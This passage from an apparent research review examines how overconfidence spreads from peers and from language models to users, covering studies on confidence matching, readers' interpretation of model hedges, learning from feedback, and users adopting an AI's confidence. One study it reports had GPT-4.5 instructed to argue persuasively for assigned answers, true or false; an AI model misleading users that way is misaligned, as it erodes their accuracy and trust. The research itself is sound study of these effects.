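Study 2 shows the basic effect. The partner's guesses actually ranked around the 25th percentile, and she claimed to be around the 90th in one condition and around the 27th in the other. Participants who saw the inflated claims overplaced themselves by 15 points. Those who saw the modest claims underplaced themselves by 11 points, and those who saw no partner underplaced themselves by only 2. Everyone who saw a partner also saw her actual rank, so they could tell whether her claims were inflated. Participants also had a small incentive to be accurate, because the five best-calibrated and most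 accurate guessers entered a $30 raffle.

In Study 3, new participants saw the answers of real people from Study 2. They overplaced themselves by 9 points more if that person had seen inflated claims rather than modest ones. The effect shrank at each stage. The invented partners' claims differed by 63 points, the first participants' overplacement by 26 and the next participants' by 9, so people passed on roughly 40% of the difference the first time and a third the second. If each further person also passed on a third, the effect would gradually die out, with only 1 point left after two more people.

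Study 4 tested whether participants copied the partner's error or just her confidence. They overplaced themselves about as much after seeing a confident partner who was good at the task (22 points) as after seeing one who was bad at it (18 points), which suggests that they copied her confidence. They also rated the overplacing partner as less competent and said she had influenced them least. The effect continued after her answers disappeared from the screen.

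The direction of the change in Study 4 is less clear. Before seeing a partner, all four groups overplaced themselves by about 15 to 20 points. Afterwards, participants with a confident partner stayed near that level, while those with a modest partner fell to around 6 points. The photographs changed between the phases, and Cheng and colleagues warn against reading much into such trends because harder photographs lower everyone's estimates. The clearest evidence that a confident peer raises overplacement comes from Study 2, which had a group without a partner.

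In Study 5, the researchers invited participants back without reminding them of the partner's claims. About half returned, between two and five days after the first session. The effect persisted and extended to an unrelated game of finding words in a grid. Most people underplaced themselves on the word game. Those who had seen an overplacing partner underplaced themselves by 6 points on average, compared with 15 for the others, so the confident partner made them better calibrated as a group.

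In Study 6, students at the University of Illinois were told that their partner attended either Illinois or Ohio State, its biggest football rival. They copied the confidence of a fellow Illinois student but showed no significant response to the rival's. The rival condition had 123 people and a 95% confidence interval from −10 to 17 points, so a moderate effect can't be ruled out. The contrast helps to exclude the possibility that participants in the earlier results gave high numbers merely because they had just read high numbers, because the rival's claims were just as high as the fellow student's.

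The *Supplemental Materials* report a pooled average effect of 17 percentile points (d = 0.65) across Studies 2 to 6. Cheng and colleagues concede that participants may have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to follow the partner. They also leave open whether other forms of overconfidence spread in the same way.

An older experiment by Paese and Kinnaly (1993), which Cheng and colleagues describe, measured certainty about individual answers. Participants took a knowledge test, saw the answers and certainty of an invented peer, and took the same test again with the peer's answers in view. Those whose peer was very certain but often wrong became more overconfident. Cheng and colleagues consider this inconclusive because participants copied many of the peer's answers, so they may have gained confidence in the peer rather than in themselves. That possibility makes the experiment more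 relevant to the proposed loop, because authors can publish a model's answers and certainty without becoming more confident in themselves.

### Why partners match their confidence

When two people make decisions together, their average confidence levels tend to converge. Psychologists call this confidence matching or confidence alignment. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bang and colleagues (2017) in which each partner answered alone and stated a confidence, and the computer then adopted the more confident partner's answer for both. Partners' confidence became more similar than that of people who worked alone. The computer's rule gave them a reason to adjust, since someone who always stated low confidence would never influence the result. But Pescetelli and Yeung (2022), in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, report that partners also align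 naturally. Blanchard and colleagues summarise one of their experiments, in which participants saw each other's answers and confidence but made no joint decisions. Their confidence began to match almost immediately, and their accuracy improved slightly.

Matching helps equally able partners because it puts their confidence on the same scale. Suppose Ann and Ben each feel sure about half the questions and get 90% of those right, and feel unsure about the other half and get 60% of those right. Alone, each is right 75% of the time. If Ann always states higher confidence than Ben, the pair will always choose her answer and gain nothing from him. If they use the same scale, they can choose the answer of whoever feels surer on each question.

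Now suppose Ben is less able, and is right 60% of the time when he feels sure and 50% of the time when he does not. If he matches Ann's scale, he sounds as confident as she does when he feels sure, but he is much less likely to be right. The table shows how often the pair would be right if they chose the surer partner's answer and tossed a coin when they were equally sure. Each of the first four rows covers a quarter of the questions.

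| Who feels sure | Equally able partners | Ben less able |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 75% |
| Only Ann | 90% | 90% |
| Only Ben | 90% | 60% |
| Neither | 60% | 55% |
| All questions | 82.5% | 70% |
| Ann alone | 75% | 75% |

Matching confidence lets the equally able pair score 7.5 points higher than either partner alone, but it makes the unequal pair score 5 points lower than Ann alone. In Bang and colleagues' experiment, too, matching produced smaller gains when partners differed in ability.

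Matching can also raise a pair's overconfidence. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that the less confident partner usually adjusts their confidence more. If one partner rises from 60% to 72% while the other falls from 90% to 84%, their average confidence rises from 75% to 78%, and their overconfidence grows by 3 points unless accuracy also improves. Several earlier studies found that working in pairs raised confidence without raising accuracy.

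In their own experiment, Blanchard and colleagues gave 105 pairs general knowledge questions. Participants worked in isolation, saw their partner's answer and confidence on a screen, or talked until they agreed. Partners quickly matched each other's confidence whether they talked or only saw each other's ratings. Talking led to the most accurate decisions, but matching did not explain those gains. Matching predicted greater accuracy only when partners couldn't talk, perhaps because they then had only a number to rely on.

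Matching sometimes changes only the confidence people report. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* inferred participants' private confidence from how much further information they sought. Without feedback on their answers, participants matched their partner's reported confidence and also changed how much information they sought. When they received feedback and had to follow a rule for joint decisions, they still matched their partner's reports but sought as much information as before. Feedback may have kept their private confidence from changing, while the joint rule still rewarded them for matching their partner's reports.

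### When sounding sure backfires

Confidence can also damage an advisor's reputation. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses who had made mistakes. In one experiment, which the British Psychological Society describes, two witnesses testified about a car accident, and people at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

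A listener has good reason to react this way. Suppose she thinks a witness who claims 95% certainty is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or only 60% of the time. An error is eight times as likely from the less reliable witness (40% against 5%), so a single mistake reduces the probability that the witness is reliable from 50% to 11%. It would take five correct statements to bring that probability back above 50%. A witness who had claimed only 60% certainty would lose no credibility, because that claim already allowed for a 40% chance of error.

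MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude that people trust confidence when they know nothing else about a source, but rely on calibration once they have evidence of it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found the same pattern with advisors in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Accurate advisors gained from sounding confident, while confident but inaccurate ones had little credibility. When feedback on the advisors' accuracy was missing or costly, people trusted confidence.

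The penalty therefore works only if listeners find out whether the advice was correct, remember how sure the advisor sounded, and connect both to the same advisor. They also need enough cases, because an advisor who claims 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time still has a 24% chance of getting five answers in a row right. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* left out the first third of each block of trials to give participants time to learn what an advisor was like, and their use of advice became stable at about that point.

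A listener who discovers the overconfidence may still pick some of it up. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments saw that their partner's claims were inflated, and in Study 4 they thought less of her ability, yet they raised their own estimates. People who think less of an advisor may therefore stop accepting the advisor's answers but still adopt the advisor's level of confidence.

### An advisor with millions of listeners

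Study 6 gives some reason to expect that users won't copy a language model's confidence when they judge their own abilities, because a model is not a fellow student. This prediction is weak, because the outsider in that study came from a rival university and participants had just written down how they differed from that person. Few people feel such rivalry towards an assistant. The confidence heuristic doesn't seem to require a shared group, since Price and Stone's students applied it to fictional financial advisors. Users are therefore more likely to become too confident in a model's answers than in their own abilities.

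People also form impressions of how confident a machine is. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), participants judged an image and could then change their answer after a person or an algorithm advised them. They switched in about 30% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, and the way they used advice was consistent with how confident people in earlier experiments had thought such advisors were. Li and colleagues directly tested whether people's own confidence moves towards an AI's.

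An advisor with millions of listeners can't move towards each of them, so matching pulls the listeners towards the advisor's level of confidence. Suppose one person starts at 60% and another at 90%, and in every round each moves a third of the way towards the other. They will converge on 75%, their original average. If the second person never moves, the first will keep rising towards 90%. A single advisor would also push all its listeners in the same direction, whereas people who learn from different peers may meet some who are too sure and others who are too cautious. The weakening that Cheng and colleagues found along a chain of people would offer little protection, because every listener hears the advisor directly.

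The credibility penalty would depend on which answers each listener checked. If a million people each checked five answers from an advisor who claimed 90% confidence and was right 75% of the time, about 237,000 of them would find no mistakes. Their five million checks would be enough to measure the overconfidence precisely, but only if someone collected the results.

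## How readers judge a model's certainty, and whether they learn to discount it

Most users of chat assistants can judge how likely an answer is to be right only from its text. If they judged well, a model's overconfident tone would do little harm, because they would discount it. They might also learn to discount it over time, as people do with human advisors whose mistakes they discover.

### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

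Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. They gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and gave GPT-4o mini short trivia questions. They measured each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities and asked it to explain its answers. Then 301 people in the United States, who never saw those probabilities, read the explanations for 40 questions each and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

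In the first experiment, 122 of these people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. One began "The answer is [A] Velocity" and gave reasons without hedging. The researchers compared the readers' estimates with the model's internal confidence, using the difference in ECE as the calibration gap and the difference in AUROC as the discrimination gap. With GPT-3.5, the readers' ECE was 0.26 and the model's was 0.10, a calibration gap of 0.16. The readers' AUROC was 0.59, not far above chance, while the model's was 0.75. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the token probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

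On the multiple-choice questions, most of the readers' calibration error was overconfidence, and part of that may come from how the researchers chose the questions. To cover all levels of the model's internal confidence about equally, they included far more low-confidence answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who reasonably expected the usual 85% and stated it every time would have been overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions does not explain the readers' poor discrimination, because the set included many high-confidence and low-confidence answers.

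Readers had little knowledge of their own to rely on. After judging the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, they chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Readers who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the model's answers on it.

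### The effects of wording and length

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanations also came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

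Each step down in certainty lowered readers' estimates, whichever model had written the text. Readers also gave higher estimates to long explanations than to short ones, and higher estimates to short ones than to the bare statement. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement. A user who asks a model for a fuller answer may therefore become surer of it without better reason.

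Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording did match, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer the model had given a low probability.

| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default text | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers, default text | AUROC: readers, matched wording |
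|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched wording closed about 70% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and about half of it for PaLM 2. GPT-4o mini's internal confidence was somewhat too low, and readers of its matched text were better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap shrank by a third to two thirds. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to fit the same ratings. Readers' ECE for GPT-3.5, averaged over all the cut-offs the researchers tried, was 0.20, still better than the 0.26 for default text.

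Matched wording did not make readers' own choices more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. It could still help an author, who can look up the answer or keep the "not sure" in what she publishes.

In a supplementary experiment with 81 more people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar. All three models in the study are now old, and no replication with current models seems to have appeared. Newer models could change the results in either direction, because they are not always better calibrated, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues found. Readers' tendency to trust longer explanations may also have changed less than the models have.

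### How readers turn hedges into probabilities

A hedge informs readers only if they take it to mean roughly what the writer meant. Psychologists have long asked people to assign probabilities to such words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these studies into average values for 115 expressions, with a mean of 336 ratings each. The values run from 0% for "impossible" through 50% for "tossup" to 99% for "definite". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues (2022), in which 35 common expressions form a roughly straight line between the two extremes.

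Individual readers differ widely from these averages. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe an older synthesis of 20 studies in which readers split into two groups, one that put "possible" near 0% and one that put it near 50%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Official glossaries give a range of percentages for each word, but *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes that people often ignore them.

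Readers can disagree about what a word like "probably" means without being overconfident on average. Suppose a model writes "probably" in answers that are right 70% of the time. If half its readers take the word to mean 55% and the other half 85%, their average confidence is 70%, which matches the model's accuracy. But every reader is off by 15 points, half of them overconfident and half underconfident.

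The evidence suggests that readers as a group hear slightly less certainty in a model's hedges than the model's usage justifies, which would tend to make them underconfident. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions of uncertainty. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher values. For "possible", the models averaged about 51%, compared with about 37% for people. This comparison is only a rough guide because it assumes that models choose their words by the same scale, and in practice their hedges often don't track their internal confidence. Still, it suggests that the overconfidence in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment came more from missing hedges than from misunderstood ones.

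### Whether hedges make people rely on a model less

In an early experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), people agreed with an AI system less often and answered more questions correctly when it used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. *U-Lens* (2026), which reviews this and later work, adds that a reader who notices several hedges in a long answer must still decide which of the uncertain parts matter for her task and what to do about them.

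Later work shows that displaying a model's uncertainty can lead people to rely on it more. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying that uncertainty. When the display marked individual tokens, people agreed with the AI more often but became no better at detecting its errors. When it marked each relation stated in the answer, people clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and said they relied on the AI more. They may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking. A model that shows its uncertainty could therefore leave more errors in what people publish than one that prompts them to look things up.

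### Following confidence that points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied what happens when a system's confidence misleads people about individual answers. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled as high, moderate or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

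The advice's confidence labels were well calibrated on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. They were reversed on seven and showed moderate confidence on the other five. Advice with well-calibrated labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 points, while advice with reversed labels raised it by only 2.

The reversed labels caused two kinds of mistake. Some participants whose first answer was correct switched to the system's wrong advice, and they did so more often when the system expressed high confidence (an odds ratio of switching to keeping of 0.46, compared with 0.14 for low confidence). Both values are below 1, so most participants kept their correct answer even against confident advice. The larger loss came when participants whose first answer was wrong received correct advice with low confidence. Most of them kept their wrong answer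 (an odds ratio of 5.96 for keeping it), whereas most switched when the correct advice came with high confidence (0.53).

Participants also rated how useful the advice was, from 1 to 4. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Calibration made much less difference, with averages of 2.21 for well-calibrated labels and 2.09 for reversed ones. A developer relying on these ratings would therefore have more reason to make a system sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

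Reversed labels make wrong answers seem more reliable than right ones, which is more misleading than ordinary overconfidence. A typical overconfident model sounds sure of both, so its certainty doesn't help readers tell them apart. Every participant also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the results. The study never told participants whether the advice had been right, so it could not test whether they would learn to distrust the labels.

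### Learning from immediate feedback

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this kind of learning directly. On each of 50 trials, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence, and decided whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each trial, participants found out whether they had judged correctly, and they earned a cent for each correct judgement.

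One group saw an overconfident AI that was right half the time. The best strategy was to reject any answer with a stated confidence below 75%. In the first ten trials, the group judged the AI correctly 55% of the time and accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten, they judged it correctly 87% of the time and accepted 19% of its wrong answers.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence c into a person's estimate v of its accuracy:

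log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to changes in its confidence. After each trial, she adjusts both in proportion to the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and v. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, while w rose from roughly 0.6 to 2.8. These values imply that when the AI stated 60% confidence, participants at first believed it was right about 70% of the time, and by the end only about 32%.

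The task made learning unusually easy, because an ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time. The token probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study were much less informative, and the models' default explanations were less informative still. A user of a real assistant would need more feedback to learn as much.

Feedback can also make people too distrustful. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, along with its confidence in each. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right and then learned the outcome. One group saw ten answers with accurate confidence, then five that were confidently wrong, then 45 more with accurate confidence. After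 those errors, they bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. After the fortieth question, they judged the system's answers almost as well as the other group (90% correct, against 92%), but they still bet less.

A single confident error had no significant effect in this game, but three or more did. The resulting distrust cost users money because the system had become reliable again. After the errors, the group that had seen them earned 4.0 cents per question, while the other group earned 5.2.

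### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Users of real assistants often don't find out whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people can judge an assistant's reliability without this feedback. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

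In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. During the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the advisor's answer in that conversation. Initial confidence is on a scale where 0% means a pure guess.

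| Experiment and advisor | Initial confidence | Feedback after each conversation | Advisor always right before | Advisor right half the time | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
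| 4: another participant | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, participants relied less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without it, they followed an assistant that had just given four wrong answers about as readily as one that had given four right answers. The third experiment provides the best evidence, because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Its last question was always the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who adopted the assistant's answer gave up a correct one. In the group without feedback, the adoption rates for the two assistants were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

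Prior confidence gave people some protection against false answers. In the first experiment, where participants were close to guessing on the last question, 61% followed an assistant after seeing it fail four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched to its answer by chance. Pooling suitable conversations from all four experiments, they estimated that people who were 90% confident adopted true answers about 17 points more often than false ones, compared with about 1 point for people who were 50% confident. Users mostly consult a model about things they are unsure of, which is where they seem least able to resist a false answer. Even strong confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

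The type of advisor also mattered. In the third experiment, participants were less likely to follow a one-line hint from the assistant (17%) than advice from an assistant they could talk to (42%). In the fourth, GPT-5 persuaded participants in 83% of conversations and human advisors did in 65%, although both had the same instructions. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, which may have helped, given how readers respond to length. It already had this advantage in the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a track record. People trusted the model from the beginning, and only evidence of its mistakes reduced that trust.

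In the second experiment, participants who got no feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to reject a particular answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

None of these experiments varied how sure the assistant sounded, so they test whether people notice unreliability in general rather than overconfidence specifically. The adoption rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the assistant was trying to persuade, it always disagreed in the last conversation, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Five short conversations also reveal little about habits people form over months.

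### Which everyday uses provide feedback

As with a human advisor, a user can correct for a model's overconfidence only if she finds out whether its answers were right and remembers how sure it sounded. In Li and Steyvers' formula, trust and sensitivity don't change if the user never learns whether an answer was right.

Even a careful user can misjudge a model's reliability if she misses most of its errors. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but sounds 95% sure, and a user notices only a quarter of its mistakes. Of every 100 answers, 20 are wrong. She notices 5 of them and assumes the other 15 are correct. The model then appears to be right 95% of the time, as often as its tone suggests, and more experience of the same kind will strengthen her mistaken belief that its confidence is justified.

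Programming offers some of the best feedback, because code that crashes reveals a mistake within seconds. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it on figures already worked out by hand. A program can still run smoothly and produce wrong results, though. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback is much worse elsewhere. Financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to show results. A failed job application has many possible causes besides a model's advice, and some historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a definite answer. Jones and colleagues did not measure how often users of real assistants discover errors, but they cite a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues in which most messages to ChatGPT asked for information or practical guidance.

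A discount that a user learns on one task may also be wrong for another. A user who had checked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on Sánchez's chart quiz would have had good reason to believe its stated confidence, but believing it on the whole folder of documents would have made them overconfident by 19 points. Similarly, what authors learn from checking a model's code or arithmetic may not apply when they use it to write about history or politics, and they may publish many answers before anyone corrects one.

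## What a model's confidence does to people's confidence in their own answers

A user can trust a model's answer too much and still judge her own abilities soundly. The proposed loop depends on whether she becomes too sure of what she herself says or writes, either with the model's help or later without it. A model can change how sure she is, how often she is right, or both, so researchers have to measure confidence and accuracy together.

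### Confidence that outlasts the AI's help

In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people in the United States predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each stranger, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and moved a slider to give a prediction and a confidence between 51% and 100%. Each person made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, always about new strangers.

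The AI was right on 32 of its 40 predictions (80%), and its average stated confidence was almost the same, at 80.4%. People working alone were right 64% of the time. In the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's view of the same stranger, so any change in these ratings came from what they had seen on earlier questions.

Li and colleagues measured how far each person's average confidence was from the AI's 80.4%. For example, someone who averaged 70% alone and 75% with the AI would have gone from 10.4 points away to 5.4. Across all participants, the distance shrank while the AI was present (d = 0.42) and was still smaller than at the start after the AI was removed (d = 0.30). Accuracy did not change significantly between the stages.

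The AI served as an adviser for some participants, as an equal partner for others, and as the sole decision-maker for the rest, who only watched. These roles made no significant difference to how far participants' confidence moved towards the AI's. It moved significantly less among the half who learned after each prediction whether they had been right.

| Group | Shift towards the AI's confidence while it was present (d) | Shift remaining after it had gone (d) |
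|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback after every prediction | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Someone who learns she is wrong about a third of the time has a reason not to settle at 80% confidence. Feedback can even lower confidence. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which a less accurate AI made people less sure of themselves, because its poor advice led to more joint mistakes and therefore more negative feedback.

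In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's level took their confidence further from their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its level would have improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident, so a small rise in confidence would have improved their calibration, but a large one could have worsened it.

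Among the 201 people, those whose confidence was closest to the AI's had the highest expected calibration error. The correlation between this error and the distance from the AI's confidence was −0.80 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is largely arithmetic, because if two overconfident people are equally accurate, the more confident one must have a bigger gap between confidence and accuracy. The correlation confirms that higher confidence made these people worse calibrated, but it does not show why their confidence was high.

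### Whether the AI caused the change

The experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions without an AI. In the middle stage, about nine in ten participants were less confident than the AI, so anything that raised their confidence also moved it towards the AI's 80.4%. Practice alone might have raised it, since people who have judged 40 strangers may feel they have got better at it even if their accuracy has not improved.

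Li and colleagues reply that some people who began more confident than the AI became less sure, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. But some of them would probably have become less sure without an AI, because people whose ratings are unusually high on one occasion, partly by chance, tend to give more ordinary ratings on the next. The effect of feedback does not rule out practice as a cause either, since feedback would also restrain confidence gained through practice.

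A stronger design would have varied the AI's stated confidence. If one group had seen predictions stated with 65% confidence and another had seen the same predictions at 95%, a difference in people's own confidence could only have come from those numbers. Similar experiments with human partners make it plausible that people's confidence also aligns with an AI's, but this experiment does not isolate that effect.

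The AI was also a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, rather than a chat assistant. It displayed its confidence as a percentage next to each prediction. Participants rated their own confidence in the same units, which may have made the AI's level of confidence unusually easy to adopt. No 2026 study seems to have repeated the experiment with a chat assistant.

### Borrowed confidence and borrowed accuracy

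The experiment still illustrates how a well-calibrated model could make its users overconfident. An AI that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time is well calibrated, but a person who adopts that confidence for her own answers and is right 64% of the time is overconfident by 16 points.

Suppose a person's confidence moves a share s of the way towards the model's, and her accuracy moves a share t of the way. Then

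new overconfidence = old overconfidence + s × (model's confidence − her confidence) − t × (model's accuracy − her accuracy)

If s and t are equal, her overconfidence ends up between her original level and the model's. If t is zero, as on questions she answers without the model, only her confidence changes. The table applies this to a person who starts at 70% confidence and 64% accuracy.

| Model's confidence and accuracy | What the person borrows | Her confidence | Her accuracy | Her overconfidence |
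|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Nothing | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| 80% and 80% | Half the difference in confidence | 75% | 64% | 11 points |
| 80% and 80% | Half the difference in both | 75% | 72% | 3 points |
| 92% and 70% | Half the difference in both | 81% | 67% | 14 points |
| 95% and 93% | Half the difference in confidence | 82.5% | 64% | 18.5 points |
| 95% and 93% | Half the difference in both | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4 points |

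A more accurate model therefore makes a person better calibrated about the answers she reaches with its help. But if her confidence in her unaided answers also follows the model's confidence, she becomes more overconfident about those, because her own accuracy doesn't justify such high confidence.

The 90 participants for whom the AI was an adviser show part of this contrast. Before they saw its prediction, their average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points, so it was at least 72.5%. They were about 64% accurate, which made them overconfident by at least 8 points. They gave a final answer after seeing the prediction, and their confidence in it differed from the AI's by only 3.0 points. But 88% of these final answers matched the AI's, so they gained much of its accuracy too. Their final answers were 80% accurate if they were right half the time when they overruled the AI, and 73%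 accurate if they were right only a fifth of the time. In either case, their final answers were probably better calibrated than their first ones.

Unwarranted confidence in one's own answers can also keep a person from adopting an AI's correct ones. Among the same 90 people, those who were worse calibrated about their own predictions more often kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one (r = 0.34). This is only a correlation, but it fits the common finding that people accept less advice when they are surer of themselves.

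### Language models and people on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, measured language models' accuracy and confidence. To get questions whose answers the models were unlikely to have seen in training, they combined facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, into yes-or-no questions. For example, a question might ask whether Richard Brautigan influenced the novelist Haruki Murakami, which a person could infer from the fact that Murakami was influenced by Brautigan.

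Five models answered 2,000 of these questions, and 545 people answered ten each from the same set.

| | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but far less overconfident. They also used much more of the confidence scale. They put their chances at 50:50 in about 35% of their answers, whereas the models' confidence was rarely that low.

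Stated confidence also tracked accuracy differently in people and GPT-4o. At 100% confidence, people were right 81% of the time and GPT-4o 84%. But Sun and colleagues estimated that a 10-point fall in stated confidence went with a 5-point fall in accuracy for people and a fall of about 26 points for GPT-4o. At 90% confidence, people would therefore be right about 76% of the time and GPT-4o about 58%, so a user who read GPT-4o's 90% as she would a person's would overestimate its accuracy by about 18 points.

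All five models are now old, and some newer ones are much better calibrated. The experiment that followed shows how people respond to an overconfident model, whichever model it is.

### More accurate and more overconfident

In this second experiment, Sun and colleagues asked people to answer ten of the same questions, state their confidence, and then revise both. One group revised without a model's help, another saw a model's yes-or-no answer first, and a third also saw the model's stated confidence. The model was GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, chosen at random for each question, and participants saw its name.

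| What people saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence before (points) | Overconfidence after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% | 6.1 | 14.6 |

Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 points and their overconfidence by 4.2. Seeing both the answer and the model's confidence raised accuracy by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6. These figures exclude the small changes in the group that saw nothing new.

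People in the group that saw both the model's answers and its confidence at first made 38 mistakes per 100 answers, and their own confidence implied about 32. After seeing the model's answers and confidence, they made only 30 mistakes, but their confidence implied about 16, which left almost half of their mistakes unaccounted for.

These people's accuracy rose to 70%, about the same as the average for the three models. Their confidence rose about two thirds of the way to the models' average of 92%. They became more overconfident because the models were only slightly more accurate than they had been but much more confident.

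Whether the higher accuracy is worth the overconfidence depends on what people do with their answers. Someone who only has to submit a yes or no benefits from the accuracy and isn't harmed by being too sure. But Sun and colleagues use an economic model to show that overconfidence can hurt people who decide how much to invest based on an answer.

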